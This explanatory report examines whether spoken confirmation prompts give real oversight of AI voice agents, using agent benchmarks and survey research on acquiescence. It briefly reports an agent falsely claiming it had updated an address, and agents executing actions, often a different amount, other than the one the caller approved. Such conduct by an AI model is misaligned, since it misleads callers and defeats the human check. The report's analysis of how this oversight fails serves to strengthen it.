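# User confirmation prompts as oversight for voice agents: when they catch errors and why they often fail

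## What a spoken confirmation is supposed to check

A voice agent is an AI system that talks with a person, usually over the phone, and can act through other software as well as answer questions. It can book a flight, move money or change the address on an order. Before taking such an action, many voice agents describe it and ask a confirmation prompt, such as "Shall I go ahead?" The agent proceeds if the person says yes and stops if they say no. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites Yuma Voice AI, a commercial product whose maker describes agents that look up a caller's order, obtain a spoken confirmation and then cancel, refund or redirect the order.

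A confirmation prompt gives the user a chance to stop a mistake, so designers tend to count it as a safety measure. How much safety it adds depends on how often users stop mistakes and which mistakes they can notice.

### From speech to action

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), which examines test tasks for customer service agents, describes a customer who has a basic-economy booking for three passengers from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami. He wants a nonstop flight on the same day instead. Suppose he makes the request by phone.

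The agent first has to turn sound into something a language model can work on. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common designs. In a cascade, a speech-to-text model transcribes the caller, a large language model works out what to do and say, and a text-to-speech model voices the reply. A speech-to-speech model turns audio into audio directly, with no transcript in between. In either design, the software must also estimate when the caller has finished, since a pause may end the request or come just before a correction.

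Next the agent asks for the customer's user ID and reservation number and looks up the booking using a tool call, an instruction it sends to other software. This lookup changes nothing. Changing the flight takes a more consequential tool call, which specifies the operation, reservation, new flight, cabin and card to charge. The agent works out these details and reads the customer a summary before sending the call. Under the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a widely used set of test tasks, the agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)" before any change to a booking. The agent tells the customer the new flight, the number of passengers and the price difference, then asks, "Shall I go ahead?" He says yes. The agent sends the tool call, the airline's database changes, and the agent reports that the new flight is booked.

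Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a revisable interpretation of speech becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request ready to run. A confirmation prompt asks the caller to check the interpretation at that point. Xu and colleagues also distinguish between choosing a tool, running it and verifying that it had the intended effect, such as changing a booking. In *τ-Voice*, a test of spoken customer service, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) found an agent that told a caller it had updated a shipping address when it had made no tool call.

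The agent can also misjudge whether the customer has said yes. In one of Ray and colleagues' simulated calls, the customer murmurs "mm-hmm" while the agent is halfway through asking whether to exchange a puzzle. The murmur only means that the customer is listening, and the agent rightly keeps talking. One of the three systems they tested correctly ignored such murmurs, coughs and remarks to other people only 6% of the time.

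An agent can also take an action that differs from the one the caller approved. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, compared executed actions with the approvals that preceded them. The action did not match the approval in 5 of 32 attempts on one task and 3 of 32 on another. Two other tasks, with 3 and 29 attempts, had no mismatches. In five of the eight mismatches, the agent acted on a different amount from the one approved.

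### What a yes can certify

When a voice agent asks "Shall I go ahead?", it is asking the caller to confirm that it heard correctly, that the caller wants the action, and that the action is right, meaning that the rules permit it and it will not do harm the caller has no reason to expect. The caller answers all three questions with one word, but is much better placed to answer some than others.

The caller is the best judge of whether the agent heard him correctly, because he knows which city he said. Checking names and numbers is also useful because, as Xu and colleagues note, one wrong name or number can change the whole operation even when the agent has transcribed everything else correctly. But the caller can't always catch errors in the agent's own speech. Bogavelli and colleagues found that when agents misspoke, they mostly swapped or dropped characters in codes and similar strings.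 A caller can compare a reservation number with the one in his email, but if the agent misreads a confirmation code it has just issued, he has nothing to compare it with.

Callers usually know what they want, but their choice often depends on facts that the summary may leave out. One test customer in *τ²-Bench* will pay up to $500 for two seats and, above that price, wants only her own. Another wants to cancel an air purifier, or the whole order if necessary, but neither if the refund cannot go to a gift card. A yes from either means little unless the summary included the price for the first and the refund method for the second. The omission can be worse under the benchmark's retail rules, which bar the agent from modifying or cancelling a pending order once it has changed the items. A customer who agrees to a different colour may not know that she is also giving up the right to cancel.

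Callers often cannot judge whether an action is right. The airline rules in *τ²-Bench* forbid changes to basic-economy flights but let customers move any reservation, including basic economy, to another cabin. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* reports that three language models working from the policy text disagreed on whether the Newark customer may upgrade to economy and then change his flight. GPT-5 and Mistral treated the upgrade as the way to make the change possible, while Kimi-K2-Thinking treated the ban as still in force and declined. The customer has not seen the policy, so his yes confirms only that he wants to fly nonstop, which the airline already knew. According to the policy, the booking software does not check these rules, so if the agent has the rule wrong, nothing after the confirmation will stop the change.

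Similarly, a patient who renews a prescription by phone can confirm the drug's name and perhaps its strength, but usually not whether that dose is safe to take with something another doctor prescribed. Someone who withdraws money from a retirement account knows the amount but may not know how much tax they will owe.

One answer is to have one person confirm the details of a request and another decide whether it should proceed. In Workato's *User confirmation*, the documentation for a line of workplace agents, the user confirms the details, and an organisation can route a separate approval to a manager or the application's owner. An airline caller has no second person on the line to give that approval.

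### Why a wrong action gets a yes

Some callers say yes to a wrong action because they cannot tell that it is wrong, however closely they listen. Better information might help them, and sometimes the prompt clearly should have included it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about AI agents that handle files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt displayed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

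A fuller summary can still repeat the agent's mistake, because the same agent writes it. If the agent has misread the fare rule, it will describe the change as permitted, and even a caller who listens to every word will be reassured. The summary could expose the error only if the agent knew the correct rule. The caller can, however, check for mishearing by comparing the summary with his own memory of what he said.

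Other callers could spot the error but aren't paying attention, because they are driving, the summary runs to forty seconds, or they have already said yes five times. Speech makes this worse because callers can't glance back at a spoken sentence. In 80 of the file-agent reports, users had switched on a mode that approves every action without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. People respond less to a harmless signal as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. It is probably a smaller problem for someone who phones an airline twice a year than for someone who talks to an assistant all day.

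Some callers notice that something is off and say yes anyway. Objecting is harder than agreeing because the caller must interrupt, admit to being confused, contradict a voice that sounds confident, and perhaps start again. Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the general tendency to answer yes whatever the question. Xu and colleagues warn that a persuasive voice aggravates problems of consent when the system asks for permission, though they offer this as a concern and not as a measured effect.

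In practice the reasons overlap, but the main one differs by setting. People who give opinions on subjects they know nothing about cannot judge what they are asked about. People who click through cookie banners are mostly not paying attention. In telephone interviews, people are reluctant both to disagree and to make an effort. An air traffic controller who listens to a pilot repeat a clearance is well placed to catch an error because he knows what he said, his job is to listen, and he has the authority to object. A result from one of these settings carries over to voice agents only where the same reason applies, and a remedy for one reason may do nothing for another. For example, reducing the number of prompts will not help a user who does not know the fare rules.

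### Catch rate and false refusal rate

Two numbers describe how well a confirmation prompt works. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong actions that users refuse or correct when asked. The false refusal rate, *f*, is the share of right actions that they refuse. If a share *e* of all proposed actions is wrong, then wrong actions that still go through make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all proposals, and right actions that users turn down make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Among the actions that users approve, the share that is wrong is

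*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 50 of them are wrong. Users catch half of the wrong ones (*d* = 50%) and refuse 2% of the right ones (*f* = 2%). Then 25 wrong actions go ahead. Of the 950 right actions, users refuse 19 and approve 931. So 25 of the 956 approved actions, or about 2.6%, are wrong. The prompt halves the number of errors but adds 1,000 questions and 19 needless refusals.

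The catch rate means little without the false refusal rate. Users who refused 4.4% of actions at random would also refuse 44 in 1,000, the same number as in the example, but about 48 of the 50 wrong actions would get through, and the error rate among approved actions would be the same as among proposed ones. A company that logged only the number of refusals could not distinguish these users from the ones who catch half of all errors.

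The catch rate is also an average over errors of very different kinds. The following split is invented, but it gives the same totals as the example:

| Kind of error | Wrong actions | Catch rate | Caught | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misheard | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Caller does not want it | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Against a rule, or harmful | 20 | 5% | 1 | 19 |
| All | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

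Here the caller could not judge 19 of the 25 errors that get through. If speech recognition improves so that the agent mishears only 2 requests instead of 20, equally alert callers catch about 9 of 32 wrong actions, and the overall catch rate drops from 50% to 28%. About 23 errors still get through, only slightly fewer than the original 25.

Ray and colleagues had human raters trace failed calls to their first critical error. Among tasks that agents failed even with clean audio, the raters attributed 13 failures to faulty reasoning and 10 to transcription. Among tasks that agents failed only with noise, accents and interruptions, they attributed 16 to each. Many of these calls never reached a confirmation prompt, so the counts can't be used to fill in the table. They do suggest that mishearing, the kind of error callers are best at catching, accounts for well under half of agents' errors.

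### Oversight, courtesy and proof

A confirmation prompt is reliable oversight for a given kind of error if ordinary users catch enough of those errors that the rest are tolerable, without rejecting so many correct actions that the service becomes useless. They must also keep doing so once the prompt is familiar. The share of errors they need to catch depends on how much damage an error does and how often the agent makes one. If an airline will accept one wrong rebooking per 1,000 requests, callers need to catch 98% of errors when 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong, and 80% when 0.5% are.

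Anyone who claims such a figure has to measure it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent is more autonomous than its configuration states when human approvals are pro forma. It lists data that would count as evidence that approval works: how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, whether the prompt displays the consequences, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also describes a direct test in which testers slip in materially incorrect proposals, block them before they take effect, and see whether the reviewers notice. That test should carry the most weight, because the testers know which proposals are wrong and can compute *d* from the reviewers' answers.

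Benchmarks for voice agents do not include this number. Bogavelli and colleagues mark an agent down when it skips a required confirmation, but this does not measure whether asking helped. The callers in these tests are also software. Ray and colleagues give their simulated caller the agent's words as text, so it does not mishear the summary, and it does not get distracted. They describe it as more patient than real users, with a perfect memory.

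A confirmation can be useful for reasons other than oversight. As a courtesy, it tells callers what is about to happen and gives them a moment to change their minds, even if they never catch an error. As legal proof, a recorded yes lets a company show later that the customer agreed to the terms it read out. This requires a recording in which the terms are audible, but it doesn't matter whether the customer would have noticed a mistake. These uses can conflict with oversight. If the agent has the fare rule wrong, the Newark customer's yes doesn't stop the error, but it gives the airline a recording of him agreeing to pay for the change.

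## Telephone surveys and the tendency to say yes

Pollsters had trouble with acquiescence, the habit of saying yes regardless of the question, long before voice agents existed. Like a voice agent's callers, people who answer telephone surveys listen to a stranger's voice, answer aloud and want to finish quickly. Research on their acquiescence gives a first estimate of how many callers might approve an action whatever it was.

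### How to detect an empty yes

Counting yes answers cannot reveal acquiescence, because if 60% of people agree that airlines should let customers cancel any ticket for free, 60% may believe it. In the standard test, interviewers read the statement to a random half of the sample and its opposite to the other half. Both halves should hold much the same views, so without acquiescence, the share who agree with the statement should match the share who disagree with its opposite.

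Suppose 500 people hear "Airlines should let customers cancel any ticket for free" and 300 (60%) agree. Another 500 hear the same statement with "should not" in place of "should", and 250 (50%) agree. If everyone answers, the two percentages should add up to 100%, since nobody can consistently hold both views. They add up to 110%, and the extra 10 points are the excess agreement.

The excess could come from people who agree with anything. Suppose they make up a share *a* of respondents, everyone else answers truthfully, and a share *p* of the truthful respondents favour free cancellation. Then agreement with the statement is *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, and agreement with its opposite is *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). The two add up to 1 + *a*, whatever *p* is. In the example, *a* is 10% and *p* is about 56%. The first group's answers alone aren't enough to work this out, because 60% agreement is equally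 consistent with no yes-sayers and 60% support, and with 20% yes-sayers and 50% support among the rest.

Some people say no to everything, and they offset the yes-sayers in this calculation. To count the two groups separately, researchers ask the same person about both opposing statements. Anyone who agrees with both or disagrees with both has given contradictory answers. But respondents may notice the trick, and a person with mixed feelings can partly mean both answers.

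Krosnick (1999) pooled many such tests in *Survey Research*, a review of the field. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies that put both versions to the same people, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. He estimates the average effect at about 10 points and reports comparable evidence for true/false and yes/no questions.

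The bias affects questions of fact as well as opinion. People answer yes/no factual questions correctly more often when the right answer is yes. When they admit to guessing on true/false questions, they choose "true" more often than "false". When a voice agent proposes a wrong action and asks for confirmation, the right answer is no, so the bias makes the caller more likely to approve the error the prompt is meant to catch.

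If 10% of callers approved whatever the agent proposed, the catch rate could not exceed 90%, however obvious the errors were. An airline that needed callers to catch 98% of errors could not reach its target. But the survey figure may overstate or understate the share of callers who approve everything, depending on why people acquiesce.

### Politeness, deference and saving effort

Many psychologists have explained acquiescence by personality, but the evidence that Krosnick reviews only partly supports them. They argue that some people are agreeable in all their dealings, and that agreeing is more polite than contradicting. If that were the main cause, the same people should say yes too readily in every questionnaire, year after year, and give way to others in the rest of their lives. A person's tendency to acquiesce is fairly stable over a month (a correlation of about 0.75) but much less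 so over four years (about 0.35). Acquiescence on one set of yes/no questions barely predicts acquiescence on another set in the same sitting (0.16). Acquiescent people are somewhat more sociable and cooperative than others, but most studies that looked for a link with conformity or compliance did not find one.

Sociologists have pointed instead to the relationship between interviewer and respondent. Lenski and Leggett (1960) found that respondents of lower social status more often agreed with contradictory statements, and suggested that these respondents were deferring to an interviewer they saw as their superior. If so, acquiescence should rise with the social distance between the two. Several later studies also found more acquiescence among people of lower status, but Krosnick counted just as many that did not.

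A voice agent has no social class, but it can access the booking and appears to know the fare rules, while the caller has neither advantage. Callers could therefore defer to it as they might to an interviewer who seems better informed, even if they don't defer to it as they would to someone of higher rank. The survey studies offer little help in judging how strong that effect would be, because they compared respondents by status and not by how knowledgeable the interviewer seemed.

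Krosnick's own explanation is satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on. To answer accurately, a respondent has to interpret the question, search memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgement, and express the judgement as one of the available answers. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly, while in strong satisficing they skip the memory search and the judgement and pick an answer that sounds reasonable.

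Both forms can lead to a yes. People who consider an assertion usually begin with reasons it might be true, so someone who tires early stops before reaching the reasons against it. Politeness matters mainly for people who don't consider the assertion at all, who can still agree because it is the polite thing to do.

According to the theory, satisficing increases with the difficulty of the task and decreases with the respondent's ability and motivation. Awkward wording, an interviewer who reads quickly and distractions in the room make the task harder. Practice in thinking about the topic increases ability. Motivation depends partly on fatigue and on whether the respondent believes the answers will have any consequences. Acquiescence should therefore be more common on hard questions, among tired people and among people with weaker cognitive skills. The studies in Krosnick's review support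 all three predictions. The main reason to prefer this theory is that neither of the rival explanations accounts for that pattern.

However, people who regard a topic as unimportant, or who hold their opinions on it with little confidence, do not acquiesce more than others. This casts some doubt on the assumption that callers will listen carefully because the booking matters to them, though caring about a political issue is a much weaker incentive than being about to lose $400.

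If satisficing is the main cause, the 10-point average conceals a wide range. "You're flying on Tuesday, is that right?" is an easy question, and few callers should say yes to the wrong day. A question about whether to upgrade to economy and then change the flight, at a price difference that depends on the fare class, is hard, and more people will take the easy way out. Ignorance then does double damage. The caller can't tell whether the action is right, and is also more inclined to agree. (People will even offer opinions on things that don't exist, a related problem with its own literature.)

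### What the telephone adds

Holbrook, Green and Krosnick (2003), in *Telephone versus Face-to-Face Interviewing of National Probability Samples with Long Questionnaires*, asked whether people satisfice more on the phone than in person. They found 48 earlier studies comparing telephone and face-to-face interviews. About half had designs that made the comparison hard to interpret, such as interviewing the same people twice, and none of the rest compared signs of satisficing.

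They therefore reanalysed three national US surveys. In each, interviewers had put nearly the same long questionnaire to one sample face to face at home and to a separate sample by telephone, dialling random numbers. The percentages below are adjusted for differences between the samples, with the face-to-face figure first in each pair.

| Survey | People interviewed | Response rate | "Agree" or "yes" answers | "No opinion" answers |
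|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976, University of Michigan | about 2,500 in the acquiescence analysis | 74% / 59–70% | 33% / 37% | 62% / 69% |
| 1982, National Election Study | 1,418 / 998 | 72% / 62% | not measured | 17% / 24% |
| 2000, National Election Study | 1,006 / 801 | 64% / 57% | 31% / 33% | 11% / 19% |

Telephone samples tend to include fewer people with little education or a low income, and these people may satisfice at different rates from others. Holbrook and colleagues therefore controlled for education, income, race, sex, age, marital status and employment. These controls can't remove every difference, because more people refused the telephone interview than the home interview, and those who refused may have differed from participants in ways the questionnaires didn't record.

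In 1976 the measure of acquiescence used three agree/disagree questions, about free speech, peace in the Middle East and women in politics, and two of the three went only to random subsamples. In 2000 it used mainly yes/no questions about whether George W. Bush and Al Gore had ever made the respondent feel angry, hopeful, proud or afraid. Holbrook and colleagues calculated the share of these questions that each person answered with "agree" or "yes".

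The telephone added four points to acquiescence in 1976 and two in 2000. Both differences are statistically significant, but they are small compared with the roughly 10 points found in surveys of every kind, so most of the tendency to say yes has nothing to do with the telephone. The increase was somewhat larger among less educated respondents, from 38% to 43% in 1976 and from 29% to 32% in 2000. This difference between education groups was too small to be conclusive for acquiescence alone, but when Holbrook and colleagues combined all their measures of satisficing, the effect of the telephone was reliably stronger among people with less education.

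Even the two to four points are uncertain, because neither survey read opposite statements to different halves of the sample. Holbrook and colleagues counted yes answers, and a yes to "Has Al Gore ever made you feel proud?" may be true. The comparison works only if people in the two samples had the same feelings about Gore. In the 2000 survey, better-educated respondents said yes more often than others, the opposite of what satisficing theory predicts. A likely explanation is that people who follow politics have more feelings about politicians. If so, the measure picked up real opinions along with the bias.

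The other signs of satisficing make the result more believable. In all three surveys, people on the telephone chose "no opinion" seven or eight points more often. Among respondents in 1982 who had not finished high school, the rate was 46% by telephone and 32% face to face. In the two surveys that measured it, telephone respondents were more inclined to give every item on a list the same rating. In 2000, 9% of them complained about the length of the interview, against 1% of those interviewed face to face, and interviewers rated them as less interested and less cooperative.

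The rise in "no opinion" answers is hard to apply to confirmation prompts, which have no such option. A caller who would have told a pollster "no opinion" must tell the voice agent yes or no. Krosnick argues that some people think harder when they can't answer "no opinion". Others presumably say yes as the next easiest answer, because it ends the conversation sooner.

### Pace, silence and a pan on the stove

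Holbrook and colleagues suggest several reasons why the telephone might encourage satisficing, but they did not test them against each other.

Pace is the best-supported explanation. The interviews in 2000 took about 65 minutes by telephone and 71 in person. A few seconds of silence feel awkward on the phone, but a respondent at home can see that the interviewer is writing. Telephone interviewers may also hurry because respondents can easily hang up. People tend to match the speed of the person they are talking to, so a fast interviewer leaves them less time to understand the question and think about it.

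The telephone also removes visual cues. An interviewer in the room can notice a puzzled look and explain the question again, and respondents can see that the interviewer takes the task seriously. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Drolet and Morris (2000) in which pairs of people cooperated better on a task when they faced each other than when they stood side by side and could not see each other. The experiment was about bargaining and cooperation, so it is only indirect evidence about surveys.

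Finally, people on the phone may be doing something else. They can cook dinner, pay bills or watch television without the interviewer knowing, and so without seeming rude. Nobody could observe how many of the respondents did this. Multitasking seems likely to matter at least as much for voice agents, since people often choose to talk to one because their hands or eyes are busy.

These interviews were long, many over an hour, and Holbrook and colleagues warn against applying their results to shorter ones. A call to change a flight takes a few minutes, which leaves little time for fatigue. But the 1976 questions came early in the interview, so fatigue can hardly explain the four-point difference in that survey. The other causes, hurry and distraction, are just as possible in a short call.

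### When the interviewer is software

Polling firms have begun to use voice agents as interviewers, and this should show whether people acquiesce to a machine. So far the trials have mostly tested whether people will talk to one at all. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) had an AI interviewer call 104 members of an American survey panel with questionnaires of 46 or 123 questions. The system told people at the start that it was an AI. Seventy people picked up, of whom 29 hung up during the introduction and 30 finished. Of those who finished, 86% rated the experience as neutral or better. The study did not measure acquiescence, and 30 completed interviews were too few to detect a difference of a few points.

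Their trial shows how software changes the pace of a call. In the first round, delays produced silences that confused people, and sometimes the respondent and the software each waited for the other to speak. For the second round, the team cut the delays and had the system prompt anyone who went quiet. That kept the conversation moving, but a prompt during a silence can also hurry someone who is still thinking. The software could in principle wait indefinitely, so the designer decides how long respondents have to answer.

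The polling company Gallup has tested AI interviewers on a larger scale, with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages. In *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, Marlar and Leon suggest that people may be less inclined to say yes to an AI interviewer, because the interview resembles a form that they fill in alone and at their own speed. They think it equally possible that the bias will persist if the voice sounds convincingly human. They present this as a question to test and report no result.

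People may stay polite to an interviewer even when they know it is a machine. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew they were dealing with an AI still rated it above the midpoint of the scale for friendliness. This is only weak evidence that they would be too polite to object, because people can find a voice friendly and still contradict it.

A text experiment comes much closer to a confirmation prompt. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) describes an online survey in which 1,800 American adults typed answers to a chatbot. For a randomly chosen third of them, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category, told the respondent the category, and asked, "Is that correct?" For example, someone who wrote that groceries were too expensive might be asked to confirm that the answer was about the cost of living. Three human coders,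 who had no reason to please anyone, later sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question.

Respondents accepted between 92% and 96% of the chatbot's categories, while the coders agreed with only 61% to 91%. These figures also give a rough upper limit on the share of errors that respondents caught. When people gave reasons for their view of the economy, 33% of the chatbot's categories were wrong if the coders were right, but respondents rejected only 4% of all categories. Even if every rejected category was wrong, respondents caught at most 4 of every 33 errors, or 12%. The last column repeats this calculation for each question, assuming the coders' sample was typical.

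| Question | Respondents said yes | Coders agreed | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% | 20% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% | 44% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% | 12% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% | 18% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% | 36% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, which surely explains some of it. The rest may be legitimate, because respondents knew what they had meant, while the coders had only the typed words. Many of the disputed categories were probably also close to what respondents meant, since those who did reject a category often chose a closely related one, such as inflation instead of jobs. Accepting "inflation" for "the cost of living" is not a missed error in the way that accepting "Newark" for "New York" is.

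Still, the result is discouraging. The chatbot asked people whether it had understood them correctly, which is the question they are best placed to answer, and they could reread the category on a screen. A caller who hears the same question once, at the speaker's pace, has a harder task. The chatbot ran on a model descended from GPT-3. A current model would sort the answers better, so people would be shown fewer errors, but they would be no better at rejecting the ones that remained.

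These respondents differ from an airline's customers mainly in what they stand to lose. A wrong category had no consequences for the respondents, whereas a wrong flight costs the customer money, and according to the theory, people make more effort when their answers have consequences. But saying no is also easier in an ordinary survey, where the interviewer goes on to the next question, than on a call with a voice agent, where the caller has to sit through another summary. The fear of loss should easily outweigh that inconvenience for a large bank transfer, but when the call has been long and only a $12 change to an order is at stake, many people will probably decide that the summary sounded about right.

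## Survey answers about things respondents know nothing about

In 1947 Sam Gill, an American market researcher, published the results of a survey about the Metallic Metals Act, which he had invented, in the magazine *Tide*. Respondents could answer that the Act would be a good move for the United States, that it would be good but was a matter for the individual states, that it was fine for foreign countries but unnecessary in America, or that it had no value. Reportedly, 70% of respondents chose one of these four answers.

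Pollsters often repeat this story, but the evidence for it is poor. In his article, Gill didn't report how many people he had asked, what sort of people they were or how hard the interviewers pressed them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two survey researchers, later looked for records of the study, found none, and concluded that it was only an anecdote. One retelling gives 60% instead of 70%. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) still list Gill's result as a research finding in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, and credit it to Stanley Payne, who had only written about Gill's survey.

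A pseudo-opinion is an answer about something the respondent knows nothing about. Researchers can't easily tell pseudo-opinions from real ones in an ordinary survey, but they can when they ask about an invented law, because nobody knows anything about it. Callers who approve a flight change without knowing the fare rules are in a similar position to respondents asked about an invented law, although the fare rules exist and somebody could look them up.

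### The Public Affairs Act of 1975

In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether they favoured repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which never existed. Some respondents heard only the question, though they could volunteer that they didn't know. Others, chosen at random, first had an explicit chance to say they had no opinion.

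*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, reports that 33% of the Cincinnati-area sample took a side, so the figure is not a national estimate. When interviewers offered "no opinion" first, the share fell to around one in ten, according to *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010). In another of Bishop's experiments, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share who took a side from 24% to 4%, according to HuffPost's *Beware*.

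The 33% includes people who opposed repeal as well as people who favoured it, so it doesn't mean a third of callers would approve an action they knew nothing about. About two-thirds of respondents gave no opinion, even though nobody had invited them to decline. But declining was easier for them than it would be for a caller, who has to approve the flight change or go without it.

Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, ran a similar experiment with three invented issues and then repeated it. They concluded that people answer largely because they feel pressured by how interviewers ask the question and handle a "don't know". A designer can change both. A voice agent that responds to "I'm not sure" by asking "Shall I go ahead?" again pressures the caller.

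Sturgis and Smith tried the experiment in Britain in 2006, with face-to-face interviews. There, 15% of people said they supported or opposed a fictitious Monetary Control Bill, and 11% did so for an Agricultural Trade Bill. These shares are lower than Bishop's, probably because people could also choose "neither support nor oppose". Between a fifth and a quarter chose that answer, and many of them may have done so to avoid admitting ignorance.

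People who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on either bill. Although interest and knowledge usually go together, people who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to give one, but this result was statistically significant only for the agricultural bill. Similarly, a caller who thinks of himself as an experienced traveller might approve a fare change more readily than one who knows the rules.

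### Guessing from the wording

When people are asked about invented laws, their answers are related to the law's name and to their own politics. Random answering, which the political scientist Philip Converse suggested in the 1960s was common among people without opinions, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

According to Smith, some people who give these answers confuse the invented law with a real one, some guess what it does from its name, and others pick an answer blindly to hide their ignorance. Guessing from the name seems to be common. Schuman and Presser asked Americans about the Monetary Control Act, a real proposal so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of it. Many respondents apparently supported it because they opposed inflation and assumed from the name that the Act would fight it, but it actually dealt with bank regulation.

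People also judge a proposal by who supports it. In 2013 the polling company YouGov repeated the Public Affairs Act question online for HuffPost, with "unsure" as an option. YouGov told one group that "some people" wanted to repeal the Act, and 85% were unsure, 9% agreed and 6% disagreed. It told a second group that President Obama wanted to repeal the Act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, against 3% of Democrats. It told a third group that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, and 28% of Democrats disagreed, against 4% of Republicans. Respondents knew nothing about the Act, but those in the second and third groups had a view of the people who wanted to repeal it. Similarly, a caller may approve a voice agent's proposals because they trust the airline.

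Andersen and colleagues tested the effect of names in a 2019 online survey of 1,288 German adults. They asked for a positive or negative opinion of 14 organisations, six of them made up. A random half of respondents saw a "don't know" button. The rest could skip a question by clicking "continue", but nobody told them this. Each cell gives the positive share, then the negative share.

| Invented organisation | No "don't know" button | "Don't know" button |
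|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 69% / 17% | 48% / 15% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 65% / 13% | 32% / 9% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 43% / 22% | 14% / 8% |
| World Space Agency | 39% / 20% | 14% / 7% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 33% / 33% | 12% / 12% |
| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | 23% / 17% | 3% / 4% |

An environmental court sounds like a good thing, and most people approved of it. Opinion on the Nuclear Forum split evenly, as one might expect in a country divided over nuclear power. People can't tell from its name what the Herbert Schmaar Foundation does, and few had an opinion of it when they could say "don't know".

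Andersen and colleagues also timed the answers and found that pseudo-opinions came faster, on average, than admissions of ignorance. This suggests that people glanced at the name, formed an impression and clicked. Earlier researchers had thought respondents puzzled over an unfamiliar name until they worked out what it might mean, which should have made pseudo-opinions slower. The typical answer took about three seconds. There was no interviewer to impress, so people who answer aloud may think for longer.

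Real laws can produce similar results. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* describes experiments on the USA Patriot Act, a well-known law whose contents were largely unfamiliar to the public. The paper reports that opinions of the Act varied greatly with the question's wording, because people looked to the question for information they didn't have.

A caller who doesn't know the fare rules has to rely on the agent's summary in the same way, and the agent chooses how to word it. It can describe the same action as "I'll upgrade you to economy so that you can take the nonstop flight" or "I'll change your cabin to get around the ban on changing basic-economy flights." The first sounds like good service, and the second sounds like something to ask about.

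### Turning the statement round

Questions about an invented law show who answers without knowledge, but not how strongly those people favour yes over no. Measuring that requires opposite versions of a statement, as in the standard test for acquiescence. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, used this method for 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories across six surveys in the United States and China. Each respondent received a random mixture of original and reversed statements, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump". Respondents counted as believing the rumour if they called the first statement true or the second false.

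On 52 of the 53 questions, the estimated share of believers was higher when believers had to agree than when they had to disagree. The largest differences exceeded 40 points. One question asked whether the FBI director had told Congress about newly found Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election, which he had. In one version, 64% of people appeared to believe this, compared with 22% in the other. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, as Hill and Roberts assume in their correction, the true figure is 43%, halfway between the two.

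Some of the reversed statements were not exact opposites, which could have created differences in the answers. But the average bias was slightly larger on the 35 questions where adding or removing "not" gave a clear opposite (8.9 points) than on the rest (7.3 points). Inattention doesn't fully explain the bias either, because Hill and Roberts excluded people who failed attention checks.

The bias was generally larger in China than in the United States. Hill and Roberts suggest this is because many of the rumours concerned American politics, which Chinese respondents knew less about. The largest difference they report among the rumours, 43 points, came from asking people in China whether Barack Obama was born outside the United States. This fits the idea that people say yes by default when they don't know, though the two samples differed in other ways.

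Within the American sample, the bias was larger among people who were very conservative or very liberal, younger, less educated or less comfortable with numbers. People were also more prone to it when a statement suited their politics. That is a bad sign for confirmation prompts, because the action a voice agent proposes usually suits the caller, as with the Newark customer who wants to hear that he can fly nonstop.

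### What a guess is worth

True/false tests have a similar problem. Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, reported in 1942 that students who guess favour "true". If half of a class knows every answer and the other half guesses "true" 60% of the time, the class will score 80% on true statements and 70% on false ones.

A confirmation prompt works like a true/false test in which right actions are the true statements and wrong actions are the false ones. Suppose a share *k* of callers can judge every action correctly. The others know nothing and say yes with probability *g*, whether the action is right or wrong. Then the catch rate *d* and the false refusal rate *f* are

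*d* = *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*)

*f* = (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*)

The two rates differ by *k*, whatever the value of *g*. If no caller can judge the action, the rates are equal, and approved actions are wrong as often as proposed ones. The table assumes that 5% of proposed actions are wrong.

| Callers who can judge (*k*) | How often the others say yes (*g*) | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Wrong among approved actions |
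|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 95% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
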